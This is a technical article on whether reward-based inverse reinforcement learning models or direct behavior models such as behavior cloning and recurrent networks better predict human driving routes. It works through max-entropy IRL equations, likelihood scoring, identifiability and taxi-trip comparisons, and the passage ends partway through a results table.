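# Reward-based models versus direct behavior models at predicting human trajectories

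## The two kinds of model and the score that compares them

Transport planners, economists, and engineers of robots and self-driving cars build two kinds of model to predict sequences of human actions, such as a driver's route, a pedestrian's steps or a chess player's moves. A reward model assigns a number, called the reward, to each action a person could take, and predicts behavior by assuming that people plan, imperfectly, for a high total reward. A direct behavior model learns from recorded behavior which actions people tend to take in each situation, without using rewards or planning.

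Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the reward from behavior. It is appealing because a reward seems to describe what people want, which may well stay the same when a road closes or a toll goes up. But Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model routes and daily schedules, warn that a model can match observed paths without recovering anyone's preferences. If a model with no reward in it predicts people better, the value of the inferred reward is even less clear.

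### One driver, one trip

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues modeled taxi trips in Pittsburgh in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), using GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks. The state is the road segment the driver is on, and the action is the choice of the next segment at the intersection ahead. Their map has over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. A trajectory is the full recorded sequence of segments in a trip. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as 0.7 for going straight, 0.2 for turning left and 0.1 for turning right. Both kinds of model produce a policy, so we can score them against each other.

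Only the reward model has a reward. Ziebart and colleagues describe each road segment by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The rewards are negative, so they act as costs, and the weights are learned from the data. The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and costs stop. A trip to the airport and a trip to the hospital are different planning problems, but the same weights apply to both, so the model can also predict trips to destinations that never appeared in the data.

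### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

If drivers planned perfectly, the model could name the cheapest route and stop. Real drivers deviate from it, so the model needs a planner that turns rewards into probabilities. In maximum-entropy IRL the planner works backward from the destination. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, with V = 0 at the destination, and let s′ be the state that action a leads to. Then for every other state:

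Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the available actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations. The first line adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes after. The second line takes the log of summed exponentials, a softened version of the maximum over Q used in ordinary planning. It is close to the largest Q when one action is far better than the rest, and rises above it when several are about equally good. The third line is the policy.

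Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, work through a network of four nodes in which the reward is minus the distance. The traveler goes from node 1 to node 4. From node 3 the only link has length 1.5, so V(3) = −1.5. Node 2 offers a direct link of length 2 and a detour of length 3 through node 3, so V(2) = ln(e⁻² + e⁻³) = −1.69. At node 1 there are two direct links, of lengths 2 and 6, and a link of length 1 to node 2, which gives V(1) = −1.58. That is higher than −2, the value of the shortest route, because spare options count for something in this model. The policy then gives each route a probability:

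| Route | Length | Product of link probabilities | Route probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, short link | 2 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| 1–2–4 | 3 | 0.331 × 0.731 | 0.242 |
| 1–2–3–4 | 4 | 0.331 × 0.269 | 0.089 |
| 1–4, long link | 6 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Each extra unit of length divides the probability by e, about 2.72. This holds in general, and the reason is short. By the equations above, the log-probability of one action is r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). Add these up along a trip and every intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the total reward minus the value at the start:

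P(trajectory) = exp(total reward) / Z, where Z = exp V(start)

Ziebart and colleagues derive the same exponential formula by starting from the average feature counts of the observed trips. Of the many probability distributions over paths that match these averages, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumptions.

The simple path formula works only when each action has one certain result. When outcomes are random, V(s′) in the first equation becomes an average over possible next states, and the formula fails. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that using the formula anyway produces a model that is too risk-seeking, because it can assign a high likelihood to any path with a high enough total reward, however unlikely the outcomes that path depends on.

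The choice of planner affects predictions even when the reward is fixed. Some reward models compute the values by ordinary planning and add randomness only at the moment of choice. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The other kind of model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. A bad prediction from a reward model can therefore come from a wrong reward or a wrong assumption about how people plan.

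Fitting the weights is a matter of maximum likelihood. With a linear reward, the log-probability of a trip is the weights times the trip's feature counts, minus V(start). The derivative of the first part is the observed counts. The derivative of V(start) turns out to be the counts the model itself expects, so

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

Suppose the recorded trips contain 1.2 left turns on average and the model's trips contain 2.0. The gradient for left turns is −0.8, so the next step lowers the reward for left turns. In each iteration, the algorithm runs the backward pass to get the policy, runs the policy forward to find how often it visits each segment, compares the model's counts with the recorded ones, and adjusts the weights. It repeats this until the counts agree. When transitions are deterministic and the reward is linear, the problem is convex, so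 the search can't get stuck in a local optimum that isn't global. A neural network can replace the weighted sum as the reward function. Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood still makes sense then, though the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies.

### The same model in transport economics

Transport economists arrived at this model separately. *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) proposed what the field calls the recursive logit. At each intersection, the utility of every outgoing link includes a random term that the traveler knows but the analyst doesn't, and the traveler always takes the best link. If the random terms are independent draws from a type I extreme-value distribution, the expected value of the best option is exactly the log of summed exponentials, which gives the soft Bellman equations.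 Fosgerau and colleagues show that choosing link by link is equivalent to a single logit choice among infinitely many paths.

Zimmermann and Frejinger state that the model of Ziebart and colleagues is the same as the recursive logit. In *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, Mai and Jaillet (2020) prove more generally that planning with an entropy bonus is equivalent to planning with random rewards. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) describes the same correspondence for the wider family of dynamic discrete choice models in economics, where the same reward and discount factor lead to the same policy.

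According to Tran and colleagues, the route-choice equivalence requires that transitions are certain, rewards add up along the trip without discounting, the traveler reaches the destination with probability one, and the sum over all paths, Z, is finite. The last condition can fail on real maps because roads form loops, and Z is infinite if the model penalizes loops too little. In practice, Fosgerau and colleagues solve for the values exactly, as a system of linear equations, while Ziebart and colleagues approximate them. For speed, the Pittsburgh experiment also assigned probability only to a fixed class of reasonably good paths. Of the two fields, one interprets the randomness as human error and the other as the analyst's ignorance. Both interpretations imply the same policy, so recorded trips alone can't show which is right.

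### Behavior cloning and sequence models

Behavior cloning (BC) is the simplest direct behavior model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes BC as training a classifier with states as inputs and actions as labels. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) does this with taxi trips in Shanghai. It splits each trip into separate examples, made up of a road link, the turn the driver took and the context of the trip, and trains a neural network to give the observed turns high probability.

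A classifier trained to maximize the summed log-probability of actions also maximizes the likelihood of whole trajectories, which is the objective of maximum-entropy IRL. This is because a trajectory's probability is the product of its action probabilities and the probabilities of any chance events, and the chance events have the same probabilities under both models. But a reward model can only produce policies that its planner generates from some setting of the reward, while a cloned policy can be anything the classifier can represent. This restriction can lower the likelihood the reward model achieves, though in some cases it has no effect.

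A standard objection to BC is that errors compound. The classifier trains on situations that people got themselves into, so when it generates a trip, one odd turn can put it on streets where it has few examples. In the usual analysis, the damage can grow with the square of the number of steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the damage grows only linearly when BC is trained on log-probabilities, the demonstrator is deterministic, and one policy applies at every step. The quadratic growth can return if demonstrators randomize, as people seem to. Errors can't compound when the test is how much probability the model gives to recorded turns, because every prediction starts from where the driver really was. A cloned policy can therefore score well on likelihood and still produce poor routes.

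Sequence models also use the history of the trip. *Modeling Trajectories with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) defines the probability of the next road segment given all the segments so far. A recurrent network processes the trip one segment at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Since a car can only continue onto a connected road, one of the paper's two designs uses a fixed rule to set the probability of every other segment to zero. According to the paper, earlier reward models either ignore history or have too few parameters to capture the variety of real trips.

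The inputs therefore differ a good deal. The recursive logit uses the current link, the destination and, through its planner, the entire road map. It does not use the route the driver took to the current link. The basic recurrent formula includes the history but not the destination. BC uses whatever inputs the analyst supplies, which can make the two families harder to distinguish. The Shanghai network, for example, does no planning, but some of its inputs are the results of planning. They include the distance from the current link to the destination and the number of turns along the shortest path, which Zhao and Liang compute beforehand with a shortest-path algorithm.

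### Held-out log-likelihood

The natural score for comparing the two kinds of model is held-out log-likelihood, the log-probability that a fitted model gives to trajectories not used to fit it. For one trajectory, this is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions the person took. Averaging over the test trajectories gives a score per trajectory, and dividing the total over all of them by the total number of actions gives a score per step. Many papers flip the sign and report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better. Longer trajectories get worse scores, so per-trajectory scores are only comparable on the same set of trajectories.

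Suppose a driver makes three turns on a trip. The reward model gives those turns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, so the model's score is ln 0.36 = −1.02, or −0.34 per step. The direct model gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.95, for a product of 0.399 and a score of −0.92, or −0.31 per step. The direct model scores higher, even though it gave the first turn a lower probability. The likelihood gap (direct minus reward) is 0.10 for the whole trip.

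A gap of 0.10 means that the better model gives a trip about 11% more probability, which is very weak evidence from one trip. If the gap averages 0.10 over 1,000 independent trips, the log-likelihoods differ by 100 in total, and the better model makes the whole record e¹⁰⁰ times as probable, roughly a 3 followed by 43 zeros. That would settle which model is true if one of them had to be. Usually neither is, so it makes more sense to ask whether a new sample of trips would show a similar average gap. If the difference varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error over 1,000 trips is about 0.03. A gap of 0.10 is then about three standard errors from zero, which is solid but not overwhelming evidence. The evidence would be weaker if many of the trips came from the same few drivers. Even if the gap is certainly real, it is still 11% per trip, which may or may not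 matter to someone planning a road.

Because of the logarithm, the score drops sharply when a model gives a very low probability to a turn that someone took. An observed turn with a predicted probability of 0.01 lowers the score by 4.6 points, and one with a predicted probability of zero makes the score minus infinity, however well the model predicted every other trip.

### Other scores, and models that have no likelihood

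Most other scores evaluate a single best guess or a generated trip. Exact-match accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top choice is what the person did. At a fork with two branches, a model that gives the observed branch a probability of 0.51 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.99. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted route into the real one. Zhao and Liang divide this count by the length of the real route and cap the result at 1. Where the test data hold several real routes between the same two points, they keep the best match, so a model can score well by predicting one plausible route even if half the drivers take another. Displacement error, common in work on driving and walking, is the distance in meters between predicted and actual positions. Unlike the other two, it penalizes a wrong prediction less when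 it is physically closer to the real position, but it can also favor a path between two options that no one would take.

A clear advantage of these scores is that they apply to models without usable probabilities. Maximum margin planning, one of the competing methods in the Pittsburgh experiment, looks for costs that make each observed path better than the alternatives by some margin. It outputs only a lowest-cost path. Ziebart and colleagues call it incapable of density estimation and enter "N/A" for its log-probability.

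Path models with a short list of candidate routes assign probabilities only to the routes on that list. In the Shanghai comparison, the list is the five shortest paths between two points. If a driver took any other path, the model gives it probability zero and the log-score is minus infinity, so Zhao and Liang report no log-probability for these models. Leaving out those trips wouldn't solve the problem, because a shorter list also raises the probabilities of the routes on it. In the four-node network above, the shortest route has probability 0.657 when all four routes are listed and 0.731 when only the two shortest are. Dropping the other two routes improves its log-score by about 0.11, which is as large as the gap in the three-turn example, even though the reward is the same.

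### What makes a comparison fair

The models should receive the same inputs. A sequence model may beat a recursive logit because it sees the history of the trip, not because it lacks a reward. A BC model with the same history-free inputs as the recursive logit would help to separate the two explanations. Matching inputs exactly is hard. In the Shanghai comparison, the networks receive the shortest-path features directly and the recursive logit doesn't. Zhao and Liang reply that the recursive logit takes these features into account implicitly, by adding up link features along the way. This is reasonable as far as information goes, but the networks can also let a driver's preference for main roads change with the distance left to go, while the recursive logit has one fixed reward for each link and turn.

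The models also have to be tested on the same trips, cleaned in the same way. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of their trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Zhao and Liang dropped trips of fewer than 15 links because around 80% of those followed the shortest path and the models barely differed on them. That is a sensible way to find differences between models, but it makes the average gap larger than it would be over all trips.

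The split into training and test data can favor one kind of model. Ziebart and colleagues trained on only 20% of their usable trips and tested on the other 7,403, which suits a model with 22 features better than a large network. Zhao and Liang rotated through five equal test sets of 4,894 trips and varied the training data from 100 to 10,000 trips, which shows whether the ranking depends on the amount of data. In each study, the training and test trips came from the same city and were mostly of the same kinds.

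Tuning effort is the hardest condition for readers to check. A linear recursive logit has almost nothing to tune, while a neural network has settings such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the stopping time. Researchers also have an incentive to tune their own model more carefully than the models they compare it with. They should choose each model's settings on data separate from the test trips and put similar effort into each model. When a model with a linear reward predicts worse than a deep network, the cause may be the planning assumption or just the linearity of the reward. Separating the two requires testing a reward-based model whose reward is as flexible as the network.

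## When a reward model can match a direct model's likelihood

If the reward can be any function of the state and the action, then for every policy a direct model can produce, there is a reward that makes the planner choose actions with exactly the same probabilities. The two models then assign the same likelihood to every trip. A likelihood gap therefore comes from the restrictions that analysts place on the reward and the planner, or from a failure to find the best fit.

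### A reward that reproduces any policy

Take any policy π that gives every available action a positive probability, and let the reward be its logarithm:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

Setting V(s) = 0 for every state solves the soft Bellman equations. The first equation gives Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s). The second gives V(s) = ln Σ exp(ln π(a | s)) = ln Σ π(a | s) = ln 1 = 0, as required. The third gives exp(Q − V) = π(a | s), the original policy. This also holds when transitions are random, because the expected value of the next state is still zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) proves this as a lemma and uses the log-policy as a stand-in for the unknown reward.

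On a road map, the equations have only one solution. With this reward, exp V equals 1 at the destination, and at every other state it is the average of exp V over the next states, weighted by π. If every trip under π eventually reaches the destination, exp V must be 1 at every state.

Because every value is zero, the simulated traveler can choose on immediate reward alone, without looking ahead. The reward already encodes all the foresight in the original behavior. An action that people never take would need a reward of minus infinity, but a sufficiently negative number approximates this as closely as needed. If the direct model is a sequence model, the state has to include the trip so far, and the same argument then applies.

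For example, drivers heading to the same destination might reach a junction where 70% turn left and 30% turn right. The left turn leads to a fork, where 90% take the main road and 10% take a detour. The route probabilities are then 0.63 for the main road, 0.07 for the detour and 0.30 for the right turn.

A reward of −0.2 per minute yields the same policy if the detour takes 11.0 minutes longer than the main road and the right-hand route 3.7 minutes longer. The detour's total reward is then 2.2 lower than the main road's, and e⁻²·² = 0.11, the ratio of their probabilities (0.07 to 0.63). The right-hand route's total reward is 0.74 lower, and e⁻⁰·⁷⁴ = 0.48, the ratio of 0.30 to 0.63. The table lists both rewards, with times counted relative to the main road.

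| Action | Probability | Time reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the junction | 0.70 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Main road at the fork | 0.90 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Detour at the fork | 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.30 |
| Right at the junction | 0.30 | −0.74 | −1.20 |

### The restrictions behind a likelihood gap

On this view, behavior cloning fits an unrestricted reward model. Van der Laan and colleagues note that an ordinary probabilistic classifier can estimate the log-policy reward. The reward models that researchers use are much narrower, so a flexible enough direct model should fit the training data at least as well, but either kind of model can predict held-out data better.

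The most visible restriction is a linear reward with few features. In the Pittsburgh model, 22 weights determined the rewards of 900,000 actions. Two roads with the same features get the same reward, even if every driver avoids one of them because of its potholes.

Some models also make the reward depend only on the state. With S states and A actions in each, such a reward has S values, while a policy has S(A − 1) free probabilities. The reward therefore can't reproduce most policies when each state has three or more actions. For example, modeling a driver who dislikes left turns requires a reward that depends on the turn as well as the road.

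Sharing one reward among all destinations rules out the log-policy construction, which needs a separate reward for each destination because drivers at the same junction turn differently depending on where they are going. If drivers avoid a tunnel on the way to the hospital, a shared reward has to make it equally unattractive on the way to the airport.

Most reward models predict from the current state alone. Tran and colleagues point out that the state must therefore contain everything relevant to the rest of the trip, and that habits, earlier plans and information the analyst can't see all violate this requirement. A sequence model can infer some of these from the route so far.

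The choice of planner lowers the achievable likelihood only when the reward is also restricted, except that a planner with no randomness can't reproduce π. For example, if Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) and the reward is Q(s, a) minus the largest Q at the next state, a planner that plans optimally and adds randomness only when choosing an action also reproduces π. This works as long as taking the most likely action at every step leads to the destination.

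*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) has results that roughly fit this. With a linear reward, the maximum-entropy planner had a negative log-likelihood of 4.44 on car trips, against 3.93 for the planner that randomizes only at the moment of choice. With a much more flexible reward, the values were 2.89 and 2.97, respectively. For two-wheelers, the difference between the planners shrank less, from 0.33 to 0.23. Each model used one reward function for all destinations, so the planner still had some effect.

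### Parameters and data

For a single destination, an unrestricted reward table has more free parameters than a policy. With S states and A actions, the table has S × A entries, while the policy has only S(A − 1) free probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) identifies the S extra numbers as the state values V(s), which the policy leaves undetermined.

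A reward model needs fewer parameters because it uses the same rewards for every destination. A table of those rewards has on the order of SA entries, whereas a table of action probabilities for every destination has on the order of S²A, as the Google Maps paper notes. On the Pittsburgh map, that is 900,000 rewards against 900,000 × 300,000 = 270 billion probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues had fewer than 2,000 training trips, far too few to fit the larger table. A neural network that takes the destination as an input also shares what it learns among destinations, but it has to learn from trips how the destination affects the choice of action, whereas the planner computes this from the map.

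Sharing is also practical because Google can compute each road's reward once, store it, and answer requests with a fast shortest-path search. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

Restrictions help when data is scarce because each free parameter adds estimation error. In large samples, fitting d parameters to n trips lowers held-out log-likelihood by roughly d/(2n) per trip. Suppose a reward model has 22 parameters, and its restrictions would keep its log-likelihood 0.1 per trip below the best possible value even with unlimited data. Suppose also that a direct model has 2,000 parameters and no such shortfall.

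| Training trips | Reward model's loss | Direct model's loss | Likelihood gap (direct minus reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 1.000 | −0.889 |
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.100 | +0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | +0.090 |

The reward model does much better with few trips, the two are equal at about 10,000, and the direct model is better beyond that. The formula is unreliable when there are more parameters than trips, and regularization can make a large network behave as if it had far fewer parameters, so the direct model may catch up with far fewer trips in practice. But more data generally favors the direct model, because it removes estimation error but not the error caused by the reward model's restrictions.

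### The minimax guarantee

Another argument for restricted maximum-entropy models doesn't rely on small samples. Suppose an analyst has to predict people's trips knowing only their average feature counts. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat this as a game. The analyst chooses a distribution q, an opponent chooses any distribution with the right averages, and the analyst's loss is the expected value of −ln q under the opponent's distribution. The maximum-entropy distribution with those averages has the smallest worst-case loss.

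The proof starts from the log-probability of a trip under the maximum-entropy distribution, which is a constant plus the weights times the trip's feature counts. The expected loss from predicting this distribution therefore depends only on the average counts, which the opponent can't change. Any other prediction has a higher expected loss when the opponent plays the maximum-entropy distribution, because only the true distribution minimizes expected log-loss. Every other prediction therefore has a higher worst-case loss.

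Suppose we know only that drivers at the junction spend, on average, 1.88 minutes more than the main road takes. The time-reward model then has an expected NLL of 0.84. If in fact 83% of drivers take the main road, 17% take the detour and nobody turns right, the average is still 1.88 minutes, so, by the proof, the model's NLL is still 0.84. But a direct model that had learned the true shares would have an NLL of 0.46.

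So the guarantee still allows a large likelihood gap. It applies to a predictor that knows only the averages, but recorded trips contain far more information, and a direct model can use all of it. If every state and action had its own feature, the averages would determine the policy, and for a single destination the maximum-entropy model would reproduce it.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) extend the result to sequences that include chance events. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty about each action given only what has happened so far, so the model never conditions on events that the person couldn't yet have seen. Their guarantee assumes that the predictor knows the probabilities of the chance events and the true feature averages, that some policy achieves those averages, and that every action has positive probability.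 In practice the averages come from a finite sample, so they suggest using regularization.

The guarantee doesn't automatically hold when conditions change. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) shows that when actions have different consequences for the demonstrator and the learner, the game has to range over a different set of policies. Minimax reasoning is also open to dispute because it optimizes for the worst case, however unlikely that case is. Grünwald and Dawid decline to argue for or against it.

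### Equal likelihood, different forecasts

The time reward, the log-policy reward and a cloned policy with the same probabilities would all fit the recorded trips through the junction equally well, no matter how many trips were recorded. Their predictions would differ only if the roads changed.

The first change is to close the main road. An unchanged cloned policy still predicts that 70% of drivers turn left, toward a fork where only the detour remains. Replanning with the log-policy reward lowers Q for turning left to ln 0.7 + ln 0.1 = ln 0.07, while Q for turning right stays at ln 0.3, so the predicted share turning left is 0.07/0.37, or 19%. Replanning with the time reward gives the same share.

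This agreement follows from a result by Van der Laan and colleagues. If a change only removes actions and the consequences of the remaining actions stay the same, all the rewards that fit the behavior equally well give the same forecast. The forecast therefore doesn't require IRL. Anyone with a cloned policy can use its logarithm as the reward, delete the closed road and run the planner.

The 19% prediction may be wrong. It assumes that drivers know about the closure before they reach the junction. If they only find out at the fork, 70% is right. It also assumes that drivers displaced from the main road split among the other routes in proportion to those routes' earlier shares, which follows from the independent random terms in the planner. If most people turn left to pass the shops there, more of them will take the detour than predicted.

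If the main road reopens and the detour becomes 5 minutes faster, the time reward multiplies the detour's weight by e, from 0.07 to 0.19, while the other weights stay at 0.63 and 0.30. After rescaling, the detour's share is 0.19/1.12, or 17%. The log-policy reward is a table of numbers that doesn't include travel times, so it predicts no change.

| Model | Turning left after the closure | Taking the faster detour |
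|---|---|---|
| Unchanged cloned policy | 70% | 7% |
| Log-policy reward | 19% | 7% |
| Time reward | 19% | 17% |

A cloned policy with travel times among its inputs would also revise its forecast for the faster detour, but it would need training data in which travel times varied enough to show their effect. The time reward needs less variation because it assumes that an extra minute has the same effect on drivers' choices on every road. The 17% follows from that assumption, which the likelihood at this one junction can't confirm. A reward that leaves out something drivers care about can fit just as well but forecast badly.

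Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when the system around them changes, so a model fitted to the old rules can fail under a new policy. A reward that fits behavior in the old environment may not predict behavior in a new one.

### Potential-based shaping

The two rewards at the junction differ in a specific way. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

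r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Adding this term is potential-based shaping. Along a route the intermediate potentials cancel, so the route's total reward changes by Φ(destination) − Φ(start). That amount is the same for every route between the two points, and the route probabilities stay as they were. With a discount factor γ, the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The log-policy reward is the time reward shaped by its own value function, which is 0.462 at the junction and 0.105 at the fork. Turning left has a time reward of 0, so its shaped reward is 0 + 0.105 − 0.462 = −0.36, as in the first table. Shaping lowers the total reward of each of the three routes by 0.46.

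In a fixed environment, this is the only ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy with positive probabilities and any choice of value function, exactly one reward produces both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the same ambiguity holds for planners that randomize only at the moment of choice. If rewards can also depend on the next state, there is a second ambiguity, because an analyst can move reward between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average for that action stays the same.

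Shaping is harmless when the only change is removing roads. It is also harmless for new destinations if the shared reward includes one potential, because shaping still changes the total reward by the same amount on every route for a given trip. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, which shows that a shaping term computed from the state a person actually reaches preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

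A shaped reward stored as a fixed number for each state and action can mispredict behavior when an action begins to lead somewhere else. Suppose a new ramp carries everyone who turns left past the fork and onto the detour, with the extra 11 minutes still ahead. Drivers have the same two routes as after the closure, so the time reward again predicts that 19% turn left. The log-policy reward predicts 70%, because its penalty for the detour applies to the choice at the fork, which drivers no longer make. Driving along the detour itself has a log-policy reward of zero because there is nothing to choose. A newly built road has no log-policy reward at all, while its time reward can be computed from its travel time alone.

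Van der Laan and colleagues warn that if the consequences of actions or the discount factor change, comparisons between policies can depend on which of the equally good rewards one picks. Observing people under both the old and new conditions can remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that two environments with the same reward but sufficiently different transitions or discount factors determine the reward up to a constant. If the environments barely differ, though, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

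### Errors that compound over a trip

Errors can compound quickly when a cloned policy generates a whole trip. Suppose the policy makes an abnormal turn with probability 0.01 at each step and never returns to the usual roads afterward. Giving 1% of its probability to abnormal turns lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.01 per recorded step. But over 50 steps, 39% of generated trips go off course, and the average trip spends 10.9 steps there. Over 100 steps, the average is 37.2, more than three times as many, because a longer trip has more chances to go off course and more steps remaining when it does.

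This is the quadratic growth of the usual analysis, due to Ross and Bagnell in 2010, which the Google Maps paper still gives as a weakness of behavior cloning. That analysis holds the error rate per step constant as trips get longer. But if one policy applies at every step, longer trips also contain more examples to learn from. When the model class contains the true policy, Foster and colleagues bound the error over entire trips:

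squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here those of real and generated trips. Its square ranges from 0 to 2. N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of training trips, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 1,000 trips and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.034, whether the trips have 50 steps or 500.

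The bound also holds for people who randomize. Quadratic growth can return in that case, but it applies to the generated behavior's performance on some unknown task, where a small difference between the distributions can greatly reduce performance. The distance between the distributions is more relevant for predicting which trips people make, so the bound is more useful for prediction than for control.

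Its main condition is that some policy in the class matches the true one, which is doubtful for human behavior. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study misspecification, in which no available policy matches the true one. One of their examples is a memoryless model of behavior that depends on history. They construct cases where the best available policy's squared distance from the true one is at most ε², while that of the policy that maximizes likelihood grows like ε² times the number of steps. They also prove that every method that adds up a loss over single steps has this weakness in the worst case. Methods that compare whole trajectories can avoid it in principle, but the one they analyze is impractical to compute.

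Maximum-entropy IRL also fits a reward model by maximizing a sum of log-probabilities over steps, and it uses a narrower class of policies, which makes misspecification more likely.

Several recent papers describe the problem in settings with continuous movement. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) examines models that round continuous actions, such as steering angles, to a fixed set of values. The rounding errors can accumulate without limit unless the controlled system tends to damp small deviations. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the optimizer, because errors that barely affect the training loss can be very harmful once the model acts on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that low validation loss does not guarantee success at a task. It advises looking for the cause of a failure in data coverage, training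 choices and changed conditions before blaming supervised learning.

A planner has an advantage once a generated trip leaves the usual roads. It computes a value for every street on the map, including streets that no recorded driver used, so a simulated driver who takes an odd turn still heads for the destination. Foster and colleagues cite results in which errors grow more slowly with trip length when the consequences of actions are known, as they are for a planner with a correct map.

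## Route choice: comparisons on recorded trips

Either kind of model could in theory predict trips better, depending on how narrow the reward is and how much data there is. Most tests on real routes use GPS records from taxis. The rankings from these tests conflict, and much of the conflict comes from differences in the models' inputs and in which part of the model the researchers scored.

### Reward models against each other in Pittsburgh

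In the 2008 Pittsburgh experiment, Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum-entropy IRL with maximum margin planning, an action-based model, and a rule that picks the fastest route based on road speeds. None of these is a direct behavior model. The action-based model plans optimally and adds randomness only when choosing an action. It can therefore make two predictions, its most likely route and the route with the highest total reward under its learned weights. Every model received the origin and destination of each test trip.

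| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Log-probability per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

On a typical trip, maximum-entropy IRL gave the real route almost three times as much probability as the action-based model (e¹·⁰⁶ = 2.9). The two models differ mainly in the planner, so this is evidence about how to model imperfect planning. Some of the difference may arise because the maximum-entropy model spread its probability over a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which raises the probability of every route in the class. Ziebart and colleagues don't state whether the action-based model had the same restriction.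 They also describe the log-probabilities as those of training trips in one place and of withheld trips in another. This hardly matters here, since with 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, the values for training and withheld trips should differ by only about 0.01.

The route-matching scores improved less. Routes chosen by a rule that learns nothing from drivers already shared 72% of the distance with the real trips, and IRL increased this overlap by about 6 percentage points.

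Ziebart and colleagues discussed a direct alternative, a graphical model from 2007 that learns turn probabilities from GPS traces. They accept that it can represent the same distributions as their own model, but they object that it needs a separate set of turn probabilities for every destination and every context, such as a road closure, which would leave very little data for estimating each set. A network that takes the destination as an input largely avoids this problem, but few people would have tried one in 2008.

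A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), extended the work to shorter predictions. It used over 100,000 miles of taxi driving to predict the decision at the next intersection, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly driven route. For the next turn, the natural alternative is a Markov model, which predicts the next road segment from the last few. In *A Markov Model for Driver Turn Prediction*, Krumm (2008) trained a separate model on each driver's long-term trip history. One version predicted the next segment with 90% accuracy, where segments averaged 237.5 meters.

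Drivers often have only one sensible way to continue, which makes that figure less impressive. If errors were independent, a predictor with 90% accuracy would get 20 segments in a row right only 12% of the time. Comparing such a predictor with a reward model also wouldn't show what the reward contributes, because Krumm's model uses the path just driven, while the reward model uses the destination and ignores the path.

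### Recurrent networks in Porto and Shanghai

*Modeling Trajectories with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports the largest likelihood gaps in favor of direct models. It uses passenger trips by 442 taxis in Porto and 13,650 in Shanghai, with a small and a large map of each city. The small Porto map has 6,117 road segments and 486,268 trips, and the large Shanghai map has 60,200 segments and 3.7 million trips. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the trips, chose settings on 10% and tested on the other 10%.

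The table shows the NLL per trip when every model is given the destination. The turn tables count how often each segment followed another, separately for each destination. Bayesian IRL, a reward model that starts from a prior distribution over rewards, was too slow to run on the large maps.

| Model | Segments used | Small Porto | Large Porto | Small Shanghai | Large Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
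| Turn table | current | 6.20 | 8.91 | 7.40 | 7.38 |
| Turn table | last three | 6.21 | 8.93 | 7.31 | 7.24 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | current | 7.84 | 8.87 | 7.28 | 6.59 |
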